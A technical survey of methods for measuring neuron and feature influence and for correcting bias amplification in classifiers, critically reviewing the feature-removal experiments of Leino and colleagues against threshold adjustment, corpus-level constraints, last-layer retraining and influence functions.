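The proof is convincing only if one accepts its axioms. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) prefer an axiom called completeness, which requires the scores of all the units in a layer to add up to the difference between the outputs for a picture and for a baseline, such as a black image. Their measure, conductance, satisfies completeness by multiplying each derivative by the change in the unit's value as the input moves from the baseline to the picture.

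In one example, a unit's value is the negative of the input, and the output equals the unit's value. When the input rises from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The unit's influence is +1, because raising its value would raise the output. Its conductance is −1, because its value fell and lowered the output.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also switched off filters (groups of units that detect the same pattern) one at a time and recorded how much the score changed. In an image network, the correlation with this change was 0.79 for conductance and 0.49 for influence. In a network that classified reviews as positive or negative, it was 0.88 for conductance and −0.43 for influence. Their version of influence averages the derivatives along a path from the baseline to one picture, so the test does not cover influence averaged over a dataset.

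Leino and colleagues reply that influence measures how sensitive the output is to a unit, not how much of the output the unit accounts for, so completeness is not a reasonable requirement. This defence is fair when influence is used to explain a network, but less so when it is used to choose features to remove, because removal can change a unit's value by a large amount and the effect depends on the size of that change. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, likewise call gradient-based measures "inherently local" and warn that they can misjudge a component's importance in highly nonlinear models.

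Conductance was slow to compute until *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) gave an equivalent formula that is easier to implement. Conductance builds on Integrated Gradients, an earlier method whose inventors argued that it was the only one to satisfy certain axioms. Other researchers found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn had to use different sets of axioms to prove its uniqueness in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023).

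### Experts on ImageNet

The 2018 paper also tested whether a few influential units are enough to recognise a class. Leino and colleagues used a VGG16 network trained on the ImageNet photographs. At a layer with 4,096 units, they measured each unit's influence on a class's score, averaged over pictures of that class. They then made an "expert" for the class by keeping the α units with the most positive influence and the β units with the most negative influence, and setting the rest to zero. They tried many values of α and β and chose the expert with the best recall, the share of the class's pictures that the model recognises. For comparison, they built other experts by ranking units by average activation (the unit's value) instead of influence.

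| Class | Recall, original network | Recall, expert chosen by influence | Recall, expert chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The best influence experts used less than a quarter of the units, and as few as 1% of the units could match the original network. Activation experts needed at least half of the units to match it. It makes sense that influence gave the better ranking, because a unit can be very active in pictures of chainsaws but contribute little to the network's "chainsaw" prediction.

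It is less clear that the experts are better classifiers. A model can raise its recall by predicting the class more often, though this would normally cause more false positives. The paper reports a precision of 1.0 for every model in the table, meaning no false positives. This is surprising for a network that chooses among 1,000 classes, but it would follow if every test picture belonged to the class. Leino and colleagues don't describe the test pictures or mention using separate pictures to choose α and β.

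Higher recall is also the wrong goal for reducing bias amplification, because a model that over-predicts a class can have high recall for it. The 2019 paper therefore still uses an expert but chooses α and β by a different criterion.

### Why influence is just the weight

The 2019 paper cuts the network just before its linear final layer. The derivative of the score with respect to zⱼ is then the weight wⱼ for every input, so its average over any choice of inputs is also wⱼ. The same holds for an ordinary linear model, which has no network before the linear layer. This result follows from Axiom 1 alone, so the debate about the other axioms does not affect the ranking.

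If the output is the probability q instead of the raw score, the derivative is q(1 − q)wⱼ. Averaging this derivative multiplies every weight by the same positive number, so the signs and order of the influences stay the same. If a network has a separate score for each of two classes, the relevant output is the difference between the scores, and a feature's influence is the difference between its two weights. Removing the feature requires setting both weights to zero.

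Software can compute influence differently and so rank features differently. TruLens, a library for explaining networks, has an influence function that multiplies each derivative by the unit's activation unless the user turns this off (*Attribution Methods*). In a linear layer, the result is weight times activation, which depends on the inputs. Captum, another such library, averages derivatives along a path from a baseline to one input. Averaging doesn't change the result for a linear layer's raw score, but it can for earlier layers.

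### When to standardise

Weights depend on the units of measurement. If a length in metres has a weight of 2, the same length in centimetres needs a weight of 0.02 to give the same predictions. The feature would fall to the bottom of the ranking even though the model's predictions had not changed.

scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* gives an example based on American wages in 1985. Not belonging to a trade union has the largest weight, −0.117, while a year of age has a weight of only −0.031. But age varies by decades and union membership is a yes-or-no feature. Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation gives about −0.045 for union membership and −0.36 for age, which reverses their order.

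When features have different units, the ranking should use these scaled weights. Standardising the features before training also makes the weights comparable, but it produces a different model, because SGD is sensitive to scale. Centring the features as part of this step may reduce B by itself, so the effect of removal should then be measured against the retrained model with all its features.

When features share a unit and differ mainly in noise, scaling can make the ranking worse. In the synthetic data with 1,000 weak features, the first training step gives strong and weak features equal weight. The overall standard deviation is about 1.1 for a strong feature and 1.8 for a weak one, so scaling ranks the weak features higher, and a method that removes the lowest-ranked features would remove the strong ones first. The scaled weight measures how much a feature moves the score, whether or not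 that movement is useful. Leino and colleagues don't mention scaling in the 2019 paper, so users have to decide whether to scale, preferably by trying both rankings on held-out data.

When features are correlated, a ranking by influence may depend on which examples the model is trained on, even if the features are scaled. In the wage data, for example, age and years of experience rise together. When scikit-learn's developers refitted the model on different subsets of the data, the weight on one was positive when the weight on the other was negative.

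### Feature parity

Feature parity aims to remove the asymmetry in the features. Leino and colleagues describe it in a few sentences, which amount to these steps:

1. Compute the influence of every feature.
2. Count the features that point to each class.
3. Among the features that point to the majority class, remove the one with the weakest influence by setting its weight to zero.
4. Adjust the intercept for the removed feature.
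5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until both classes have the same number of features.

The description is unclear about whether the sign of a feature's influence or the difference between the class averages determines which class the feature points to. The two can indicate different classes when features are correlated. In the wage example, wages rise with age in the raw data, but the model's weight on age is negative. The steps also don't cover cases where the majority class has fewer features than the other class, as in the prostate dataset. Removing more of the majority class's features would then increase the asymmetry.

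The wording of step 4 appears to contain a sign error. The paper describes "subtracting" the product of the removed weight and the feature's mean from the intercept. Suppose feature k has weight wₖ and mean mₖ. Replacing the feature by its mean turns the term wₖxₖ into the constant wₖmₖ, so

new intercept = b + wₖmₖ

Adding wₖmₖ to the intercept when feature k is removed keeps the average score the same. Without any adjustment, the average score falls by wₖmₖ, and subtracting the product makes it fall by twice that amount. Subtraction would be correct if the intercept were a threshold on the other side of the inequality, but the paper's formula adds the intercept to the weighted sum. The experiments may still have used the right sign. For centred features, the sign doesn't matter because their means are zero.

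The mean is also a good choice of constant. If a constant c replaces the feature, the average squared change in the score is

wₖ² × (variance of feature k + (mₖ − c)²)

which is smallest when c = mₖ. Li and Janson prove this more generally for components whose effect on the output is linear. It doesn't carry over to earlier layers of a network. In tests on the language model GPT-2, they searched for the constant that did the least damage to the predictions. For the typical component, that constant did a third as much damage as the mean and a ninth as much as zero.

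### Searching for an expert

The second method keeps the features with the strongest influence in both directions and treats the rest as weak. It chooses how many to keep by searching:

1. Rank the features with positive influence from strongest to weakest, and do the same for those with negative influence.
2. For each pair of numbers α and β, keep the top α positive features and the top β negative ones, and set all other weights to zero.
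3. Discard the pair if the reduced model makes more errors on the training set than the original.
4. Among the remaining pairs, choose the one whose B is closest to zero.
5. If several pairs tie, choose the most accurate.

In symbols, the search is to

minimise |B(α, β)| subject to training error(α, β) ≤ training error of the original model

Keeping every feature always satisfies the condition, so the search always finds a solution, though it may be the original model. Because α and β can differ, the expert may keep many more features for one class than for the other, so it doesn't necessarily reduce feature asymmetry.

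With 4,096 features split evenly between positive and negative, the search covers about 4.2 million pairs of α and β, but scoring a case for each pair takes little computation. The score is the sum of the case's top α positive terms, its top β negative terms and the intercept, so a program can store running totals for both lists and calculate the score for any pair by adding three numbers.

Leino and colleagues mention adjusting the intercept only for feature parity, and their formula for experts changes only the weights. If the features don't average zero, removing them also shifts every score, which acts partly like changing the threshold.

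### A worked example with six features

An invented model uses six yes-or-no features to classify eight photographs, four from each class, as "painting" (class 1) or "not painting" (class 0). The weights are 2.0 for a brush, 1.2 for a table, 1.0 for an apron, 0.6 for being indoors, −2.0 for a ball and −1.3 for food, and the intercept is −1.3. The last three columns give the scores, and a score above zero means "painting".

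| Features present | True class | Original model | Feature parity | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brush, table, apron, indoors | 1 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Brush, indoors | 1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Brush, apron | 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Table, apron, indoors | 1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Apron, indoors | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Table, apron, indoors, food | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Ball | 0 | −3.3 | −2.3 | −3.3 |
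| Food | 0 | −2.6 | −1.6 | −2.6 |
| **B** | | **+0.25** | **0** | **0** |

The original model predicts "painting" for six pictures when only four show it. Both false positives have an apron and an indoor setting, which are weak features here. Each feature appears in three of the four painting pictures and two of the other four.

Four features point to "painting" and two point away from it, so feature parity removes the two weakest positive ones, "indoors" and "apron". Each is present in five of the eight pictures, so the adjustment to the intercept is 0.6 × 5/8 + 1.0 × 5/8 = 1.0. This raises the intercept to −0.3, and the model then classifies every picture correctly.

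The sign of the adjustment has a large effect on B. If the intercept stays at −1.3, the indoor picture with a table and an apron gets a score of −0.1, and B becomes −0.125. If the intercept falls to −2.3, as the paper's wording implies, the model misses three of the four painting pictures, and B is −0.375. Subtracting the product therefore turns over-prediction into a larger under-prediction.

For the expert, the search compares every combination of positive and negative features in order of strength. With the intercept fixed at −1.3, the values of B are:

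| Positive features kept | No negative features | Ball | Ball and food |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not allowed | not allowed | not allowed |
| Brush | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Brush, table | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Brush, table, apron | +0.125 | +0.125 | 0 |
| All four | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The models in the top row are not allowed because they make four errors and the original makes two. The best pair is α = 3 and β = 2, which removes only "indoors". If the search adjusts the intercept for every removed feature, it instead chooses α = 2 and β = 2, which gives the same model as feature parity.

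Neither result is guaranteed to hold for other pictures. For example, a photograph of somebody reading at a garden table has only the feature "table". The original model scores it −0.1 and correctly classifies it as "not painting". Feature parity fixes two errors in the eight pictures, but it raises this photograph's score to 0.9, so the model wrongly classifies it as "painting".

### Which data to use for B

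The definition of B refers to the whole population, so the search for an expert must estimate it from data. The paper specifies the training set for the error condition but no data for estimating B. It describes splitting the data into training and test sets and mentions no third set for choosing α and β.

The training set is a poor choice because a model that fits it perfectly has a B of zero there, even if it badly over-predicts a class on other data. Only pairs that also make no training errors would then satisfy the condition. They would all have a B of zero and the same training accuracy, so the search would have no basis for choosing among them.

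Using the test set to choose which features to remove makes it unreliable for measuring the resulting B. Suppose 100 reduced models each have a true B of five percentage points and an error rate of 10%. On a test set of 100 cases, each has about a 3.6% chance of showing a B of exactly zero. If their results were independent, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one did. Real candidates share many features, so their results are correlated and the effect is weaker. But a search over thousands of pairs would still favour models that happened to look balanced on those cases. If the 2019 experiments used the test set this way, the reported values of B for experts are too close to zero. Feature parity is less affected because it stops when the feature counts match, without using B.

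A separate validation set avoids both problems. The weights and feature means come from the training set, B for each pair comes from the validation set, and the test set is used once, to evaluate the chosen model. Each class should have the same share in all three sets. The reduced model should also be required to make no more errors than the original on the validation set, since a low training error may reflect overfitting.

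This is hard with small datasets. The colon dataset in the 2019 paper has only 62 cases, and with a validation set of 12, B could change only in steps of more than eight percentage points. Cross-validation uses such data more efficiently by setting aside a different part of the non-test data each time, retraining the model on the rest and averaging each pair's B over the parts. The test cases must still stay out of the search, and repeating the whole procedure with different test sets shows how much the final B depends on the split.

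## What feature removal achieved, and how simpler corrections compare

In the 2019 tests, removing features reduced B on nearly every dataset, sometimes by a lot. But the two largest reductions came from models that had learned almost nothing. On several other datasets, changing the threshold would probably have worked about as well.

### The 2019 results

Leino and colleagues compared feature parity and experts with L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, which removes features during training. The remaining weights can still adjust, unlike with parity and experts. The researchers used a grid search to choose the penalty's strength by the same criteria as for the experts.

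The researchers trained logistic regression by SGD on seven real datasets with many features and on the synthetic data with 1,000 weak features, and averaged the results over 20 runs. They also trained two VGG16 networks. One classified CIFAR-10 images as birds or frogs. They chose these two classes because a network trained on all ten had skewed its predictions most for them. The other network predicted the label "attractive" in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Figures below are percentages, except B, which is in percentage points.

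| Dataset | p* | B, original | Accuracy, original | B, parity | Accuracy, parity | B, experts | Accuracy, experts | B, L1 | Accuracy, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (network) | 50.0 | 1.8 | 93.0 | 1.7 | 93.1 | 0.4 | 94.0 | 2.7 | 92.9 |
| CelebA (network) | 50.4 | 7.7 | 79.6 | 7.7 | 79.6 | 0.2 | 79.9 | – | – |
| arcene | 56.0 | 2.7 | 68.9 | 0.6 | 69.0 | 1.2 | 74.2 | 1.7 | 69.4 |
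| colon | 64.5 | 23.1 | 58.5 | 22.9 | 58.7 | 22.6 | 58.7 | 35.5 | 64.5 |
| glioma | 69.4 | 17.4 | 76.3 | 17.4 | 76.3 | 12.2 | 76.7 | 17.0 | 75.4 |
| micromass | 69.0 | 0.68 | 98.4 | 0.66 | 98.4 | 0.69 | 98.4 | 0.68 | 98.4 |
| pc/mac | 50.5 | 1.6 | 89.0 | 1.6 | 89.0 | 1.4 | 88.0 | 1.6 | 89.0 |
| prostate | 51.0 | 47.3 | 52.7 | 47.2 | 52.8 | 10.0 | 90.2 | 28.1 | 71.3 |
| smokers | 51.9 | 47.4 | 50.0 | 45.4 | 50.7 | 8.0 | 59.0 | 33.0 | 51.2 |
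| synthetic | 50.0 | 24.1 | 74.9 | 17.2 | 77.9 | 23.6 | 74.8 | 5.7 | 71.4 |

Experts had the lowest B on seven of the ten datasets. Feature parity made little difference except on arcene and the synthetic data. The paper gives no error bars and doesn't mention training either network more than once.

The paper's text and table disagree in several places:

- The text puts the original accuracy on prostate at 57.7%, while the table has 52.7%. The table must be right, because B can't exceed the error rate, and a B of 47.3 rules out any accuracy above 52.7%.
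- For the same reason, the experts' B of 10.0 on prostate is slightly too high for an error rate of 9.8%. Another version of the paper gives 9.8.
- The introduction puts the reduction in B on CelebA at 95% and the results section at 98%. The table's figures give 97%.
- The text says experts removed the most bias in all but two cases, but the table has three exceptions: arcene, micromass and the synthetic data.
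- The caption says the researchers did not apply L1 to the networks, but the CIFAR-10 row has figures for it.

None of this changes the overall picture.

### Models that had barely learned

Experts reduced B most on the prostate and smokers datasets. The original models predicted class 1 for about 98% of prostate cases and about 99% of smokers cases. Always predicting class 1 would be correct 51.0% of the time on prostate and 51.9% on smokers, so neither model had learned much.

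The error identity shows which mistakes the experts corrected. On the prostate dataset, false positives fell from 47% of all cases to about 10%, and there were almost no false negatives before or after. Nearly all the remaining errors are still false positives, so a higher threshold would probably have corrected some of them too. The original model may have ranked the cases fairly well but scored them all too high. If so, the expert may have partly had the same effect as raising the threshold.

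The smokers expert is much less impressive. Its B is 39 points lower than the original's, but its accuracy is only 59.0%, seven points higher than that of the rule that ignores the features.

On the colon dataset, the original model was 58.5% accurate, while always predicting class 1 would have been 64.5% accurate. Even assigning class 1 at random to as many cases as the model did would have been right 61% of the time. The L1 model's accuracy equals p* and its B equals the share of class 0, so it predicted class 1 for every case. Leino and colleagues describe this as a large increase in bias in exchange for better accuracy, but the accuracy improved only because the model had stopped using the features.

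The synthetic data should suit feature removal best, since nearly all the features point to one class. A nearly perfect classifier exists for these data, yet no method exceeded 77.9% accuracy. L1 reduced B most but lost 3.5 points of accuracy, and the experts method changed almost nothing. If the earlier intercept calculation is right, a suitable intercept would have done far better than any of the three methods.

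The experiments probably decided which class each feature points to by the sign of its learned weight, rather than by class averages. By class averages, 1,001 features in these data point to class 1 and one points to class 0, so parity would keep only one of each. Two such features can give at most 76% accuracy, and only about 73% when B is 17.2, but parity's accuracy in the table is 77.9%.

### Models that already worked

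The CelebA network is the best-known success. False positives fell from 14.1% of all cases to 10.2%, while false negatives rose from 6.4% to 10.0%. Removing features therefore traded false positives for false negatives almost one for one, much as raising the threshold would.

The accuracy gain of 0.3 points may be due to chance. B fell by 7.5 points, so at least 7.5% of the predictions must have changed. With that many changes among CelebA's 19,962 test images, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is at least ±0.4 points. The fall in B is too large to be due to chance.

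The Arcene results are better evidence for removal. False positives fell from 16.9% to 13.5% of cases and false negatives from 14.2% to 12.3%, so the expert corrected both kinds of error. On the bird and frog pictures, false positives fell by 1.2 points and false negatives rose by only 0.2 points. Accuracy therefore rose by one point, or 20 of the 2,000 test images.

On pc/mac, the experts method reduced B by only 0.2 points and lost a point of accuracy. The search limited errors only on the training set, so accuracy could still fall on other data. On micromass, there was almost no bias amplification to correct.

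B rose from 0.68 to 0.69 on micromass, which is weak evidence that the search estimated B on data other than the test set. A search that minimised B on the test set could have kept every feature, so it should not have made B worse. The evidence is weak because B can be positive in some runs and negative in others, so the average can rise even when every run gets closer to zero.

### What a different threshold would have done

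Leino and colleagues report no comparison between feature removal and changing the classifier's threshold. This is the most serious gap in their experiments, because a new threshold can bring B close to zero for almost any classifier without changing its weights.

Wang and Russakovsky describe a simple way to set one:

1. Estimate the share p of class 1 from the training data.
2. Score N validation cases and sort them by score.
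3. Set the threshold so that the N × p cases with the highest scores fall above it.

The predicted share on the validation set then equals p. It will differ a little on new cases from the same source because of sampling. If a model has very large weights, sorting by the raw score is safer, since many different scores can round to a probability of exactly 1.

A low B after feature removal is therefore not evidence that the features needed removing. Unlike changing the threshold, removing features could improve the ranking of the cases. Suppose a class 0 case scores 0.9 and a class 1 case scores 0.4, so no threshold classifies both correctly. If 0.7 of the first score comes from a weak feature that the second case lacks, removing that feature leaves scores of 0.2 and 0.4, and a threshold of 0.3 separates them.

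The published figures allow a rough estimate of how removal compares with a new threshold. The estimate assumes that the scores follow bell curves with the same spread in both classes. On CelebA, the original network wrongly accepted 28.3% of class 0 and missed 12.6% of class 1. Under this assumption, the average scores of the two classes are 1.72 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them gives an accuracy of Φ(0.86), or 80.5%, with a B near zero. The same calculation for the other working models, with each threshold set to match the expert's B, gives these results:

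| Dataset | B of the expert | Accuracy of the expert | Estimated accuracy of the original model with a new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 94.0% | 93.2% |
| CelebA | 0.2 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| arcene | 1.2 | 74.2% | 68.8% |
| glioma | 12.2 | 76.7% | 77.2% |
| pc/mac | 1.4 | 88.0% | 89.0% |

By this estimate, the expert beats the threshold clearly on arcene and slightly on the bird and frog pictures. On the other three datasets, including CelebA, the threshold does as well or better.

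The arcene figure may make the expert look too good by comparison. If some of the 20 runs over-predicted class 1 and others under-predicted it, the shifts would partly cancel in the average B, even though each one lowers accuracy. Setting a new threshold for each run could then have improved accuracy more than estimated.

The area under the ROC curve, the usual measure of ranking, would show whether removing features improved the ranking. It is the probability that a random class 1 case scores higher than a random class 0 case. Changing the threshold doesn't affect it, so any increase after removal would come from better ranking. The 2019 table doesn't include this measure.

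### Thresholds and corpus-level constraints on MS-COCO

There is a published test of a new threshold for group-level amplification. It uses the MS-COCO predictions of Zhao and colleagues, who had proposed a more elaborate correction of their own, called corpus-level constraints. For each object, the constraints keep the proportion of men among the predictions close to its value in the training data, b*:

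b* − 0.05 ≤ men / (men + women) ≤ b* + 0.05

Here "men" is the number of test images in which the model predicts both the object and a man, and "women" is the corresponding number for women. The constraints apply to whole collections of images, so the method has to label them together. It uses a technique called Lagrangian relaxation:

1. Label every image in the usual way.
2. Compare each object's gender ratio with its permitted range.
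3. If a ratio is outside the range, add a penalty to the scores of the over-represented combination, such as "man with keyboard", in proportion to the excess.
4. Label all the images again with the penalties in place, and repeat until every ratio is in range or the method has completed 100 rounds.

The procedure needs no true labels for the test images and leaves the trained model unchanged. In effect, it learns a separate score adjustment for each combination of gender and object. One drawback is that a photograph's label can depend on which other photographs are in the batch.

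On the MS-COCO test images, the constraints cut the 2017 measure of amplification from 0.040 to 0.021. The number of objects outside the permitted range fell from 38 to 16, and recognition performance barely changed (45.40% to 45.38%). On imSitu, amplification fell from 0.042 to 0.025, but men's share of the predicted cooks rose only from 16% to 20%, compared with 33% in the training data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of the bias comes from the images, so an adjustment that ignores them can't fully remove it.

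Wang and Russakovsky corrected the same MS-COCO predictions by adjusting only the gender threshold. The model predicted "man" too often overall, so they used validation images to find a threshold that restored the true proportion of men. Amplification on the test images fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

A single threshold probably worked so well because about 87% of the objects in MS-COCO appear more often with men than with women. Predicting too many men therefore increases the male share of most objects at once, and the 2017 measure counts each increase as amplification. Because the increases have the same cause, one threshold can reverse them together.

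The comparison is a little unfair to the constraints, which allow each object up to 0.05 of amplification instead of requiring zero. The figure of 0.001 is also an average in which rises and falls cancel, so some objects may still be far from zero. It also relies on the 2017 measure, which Wang and Russakovsky criticise. Still, the result shows that much of an apparent group effect can come from a class-level shift that is easy to correct.

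### Later methods that suppress units or retrain the last layer

No one seems to have published a replication of the 2019 tests. Later researchers have developed related methods, but mostly to counter spurious features, which the experts' ranking isn't designed to do. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) point out in *NeuronTune* that L1 can favour spurious features, since these often predict the training labels well and are easy to learn. The same objection applies to experts, which keep the features with the strongest influence.

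These studies report worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of class and spurious feature where the classifier does worst. They do not report B or group-level amplification. One common test is Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which most waterbirds appear on a water background and most landbirds on a land background. Another is classifying hair colour in CelebA, where very few of the blond people are men.

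*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) describes the method closest to the 2019 one. It changes no weights and needs class labels but no group labels. The method first breaks down the activations near the end of a network into ten recurring patterns per class, called concepts. For each misclassified picture in a held-out set, it computes the small change to the activations that would most reduce the error. A concept is suspect if this change tends to add it when the network has missed a member of the class, and to remove it when the network has wrongly predicted the class. When classifying a new picture, the method subtracts the suspect concepts from the picture's activations before the final layer.

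Zheng and colleagues combine suppression with retraining. For each unit before the final layer, they compare its typical activation on correctly and incorrectly classified held-out examples of a class. If the activation is higher on the errors, they set the unit to zero. They then retrain the final layer on equal numbers from each class, and repeat both steps.

As controls, Vitry and colleagues suppressed the same number of concepts at random, and Zheng and colleagues retrained the final layer without suppressing any units. The table gives worst-group accuracy. MultiNLI (logical relations between sentences) and CivilComments (toxic comments) are text datasets.

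| Method | Dataset | Original | Control | With suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression only | Waterbirds | 45.9% | 43.7% | 63.8% |
| Suppression only | CelebA | 43.4% | 45.4% | 53.8% |
| Suppression and retraining | Waterbirds | 72.6% | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| Suppression and retraining | CelebA | 47.2% | 53.9% | 83.1% |
| Suppression and retraining | MultiNLI | 67.9% | 63.4% | 72.1% |
| Suppression and retraining | CivilComments | 57.4% | 81.5% | 82.4% |

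On Waterbirds, both methods clearly improved on their controls. The CelebA result for suppression alone is less convincing because the random control has a standard error of 17.9 points, so the experiment can't show that the choice of concepts mattered. On CivilComments, retraining on balanced classes produced nearly all the improvement.

Suppression with retraining also lowered average accuracy, from 97.3% to 94.4% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 92.0% on CelebA. Suppression alone raised average accuracy from 82.1% to 86.4% on Waterbirds and lowered it by less than half a point on CelebA.

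When Zheng and colleagues chose the units to remove with training data instead of held-out data, worst-group accuracy reached only 78.0% on Waterbirds and 58.5% on CelebA. Reducing the suspect activations instead of setting them to zero was no better than leaving them alone, because retraining could increase the corresponding weights to compensate.

The benefit of retraining the last layer depends mostly on the data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the original training data and the data held out for retraining, while keeping the total amount of data fixed. Retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data.

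This may explain part of the Waterbirds results. In the training set, 184 of 3,682 landbirds appear over water, but in the standard validation set about half do. A method that relies on classifier errors in that validation set therefore benefits from its balance without using group labels. The explanation doesn't fit CelebA, where men are about 6% of the blond people in both sets.

Suppression can also greatly reduce worst-group accuracy. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use a text description of a spurious feature to remove the corresponding direction from a pretrained network's features. On UrbanCars, a linear classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 38.7% on the unaltered features, and between 3.2% and 11.3% after three different removal methods. They also gave two of the methods correct descriptions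 of both misleading features (the background and the nearby object), but accuracy was still only 17.7% and 21.0%. They suggest that the two directions overlap, so removing one leaves part of the other, and that removal also takes out information about the car.

### Which correction to try first

It makes sense to start with the corrections that are cheap and easy to undo, since they also help to show what is wrong.

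1. **Check that the model has learned something.** Its accuracy should be clearly higher than that of always predicting the most common class. If it isn't, as on colon and smokers, the training needs attention first. Centring the features and training for longer are the obvious things to try.

2. **Move the threshold.** This takes minutes and requires only validation cases with the right class shares. If B falls to about zero and accuracy holds up, the class-level problem is solved. If accuracy drops sharply, the features are probably too weak, and better features would help more than fewer features.

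3. **Tune the training.** Weight decay, L1 and training length all affect the ranking of cases as well as the balance of predictions. The theory of Subramonian and colleagues suggests that there may be a best penalty or training time. Tuning requires retraining, but it lets all the weights adjust together, which removing features from a finished model does not.

4. **Rebalance the data for the last layer if a gap between groups remains.** This requires group labels only for the held-out examples, and retraining one layer is cheap. Corpus-level constraints are an alternative when the model predicts the group as well as the label and the predictions come in large batches.

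5. **Remove features last.** The fair comparison is with the original model after it has had its own threshold reset, on test cases that played no part in choosing the features. If the reduced model doesn't rank cases better or improve accuracy for the worst-off group, the new threshold is the better choice because it leaves the model intact.

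## Removing training examples instead of features

Another way to correct skewed predictions is to remove the training examples that did most to skew them. Retraining the model without each example in turn would identify them, but a set of 20,000 examples would need 20,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing each example from a single trained model. Several methods use these estimates to narrow gaps between social groups, but their papers don't report B.

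A correction can close the gap between two groups while making B worse, so closing gaps is not evidence about B. For example, if two groups are the same size and half of each belongs to class 1, a model that predicts class 1 for 60% of one group and 40% of the other has a B of zero. Raising the 40% to 60% closes the gap but increases B to ten points.

### From example weights to a fairness measure

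Give each training example i a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if the example counts normally and 0 if it is absent. The fitted parameters then depend on these weights:

θ(w) = the θ that minimises the sum over all examples of wᵢ × ℓᵢ(θ)

θ is the list of parameters (in a linear model, the feature weights and the intercept), and ℓᵢ(θ) is the loss on example i. θ̂ is the ordinary fit, with every wᵢ equal to 1. The gradient gᵢ lists the slope of ℓᵢ with respect to each parameter at θ̂. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss and describes how its slopes change as the parameters change. The inverse, H⁻¹, converts a change in those slopes into the parameter shift that produces it.

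1. At the minimum, the weighted gradients add up to zero.
2. If the weight of example k rises by a small amount ε, the sum gains εgₖ. The parameters must shift by some Δ to bring it back to zero. To a first approximation, the shift changes the sum by HΔ, so εgₖ + HΔ = 0.
3. Solving for the shift gives Δ = −εH⁻¹gₖ.
4. Removing example k lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so ε = −1 and the predicted change in the parameters is H⁻¹gₖ.
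5. Let M(θ) be a fairness measure, such as the gap between two groups' average predicted probabilities, and let ∇M be its gradient at θ̂. By the chain rule, removing example k changes M by about

∇Mᵀ H⁻¹ gₖ

The ᵀ means that matching entries of the two lists are multiplied and the products added. A negative result means that removing the example should narrow the gap. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) give the same derivation in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, but they use the average loss instead of the total, which adds a factor of 1/n for n examples.

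The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is a simple example. It minimises the sum of the losses ½(xᵢ − θ)², so θ̂ = 4. At θ̂, the gradient of the loss for the value 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. Each of the four losses has a second derivative of 1, so their sum is H = 4. The predicted change in the mean from removing the 10 is −6/4 = −1.5. The mean of the remaining values is 2, so the true change is −2.

The estimate is too small because it uses H = 4, although removing a value lowers H to 3. Statisticians call an example's share of the curvature its leverage, which is 1/4 here. Dividing the estimate by one minus the leverage gives −1.5/(3/4) = −2, the exact answer.

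### Rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, apply this correction to machine learning. For each example, they recompute the Hessian without that example. In logistic regression and related models, this amounts to dividing the ordinary estimate by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the example's leverage. For logistic regression,

hᵢ = qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) × xᵢᵀ H⁻¹ xᵢ

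where qᵢ is the predicted probability and xᵢ the list of feature values. To estimate the effect of removing several examples, they add up the corrected estimates.

The sum is no longer exact. Removing both 3 and 10 from the four numbers changes the mean by −2.5, but the ordinary estimates add up to −1.25 and the rescaled ones to −1.67. Each rescaled estimate accounts for the removal of its own example but not the other.

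The correction matters most when there are many parameters relative to the number of examples. In linear regression without a penalty, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so 100 parameters and 200 examples give an average leverage of one half. The ordinary estimate for a typical example is then half the true effect.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this with logistic regression on features from images, emails and sounds. One dataset had 2,048 features and 1,800 examples. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, retrained, and compared the actual changes in predictions and losses with the estimates. Their graphs show that the ordinary estimates were usually too small and the rescaled ones were mostly close to the actual changes. On the dataset with more features than examples, the ordinary estimates were about as accurate as the rescaled ones only under a strong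 penalty on the weights. On a set of film reviews, the two were about equally accurate when examples far outnumbered features. The rescaled estimates were less accurate on the sound data and on the smallest samples of the film reviews.

Their theory also favours the rescaled estimate. In an idealised linear regression with n examples and d features, this estimate is reliable when the number of removed examples is well below n/√d. An earlier guarantee for ordinary influence functions covers the removal of only up to about n/d² examples. With 10,000 examples and 100 features, these limits are roughly 1,000 examples and one example, ignoring constants. The earlier limit may be pessimistic, since ordinary influence functions could still be reliable beyond it.

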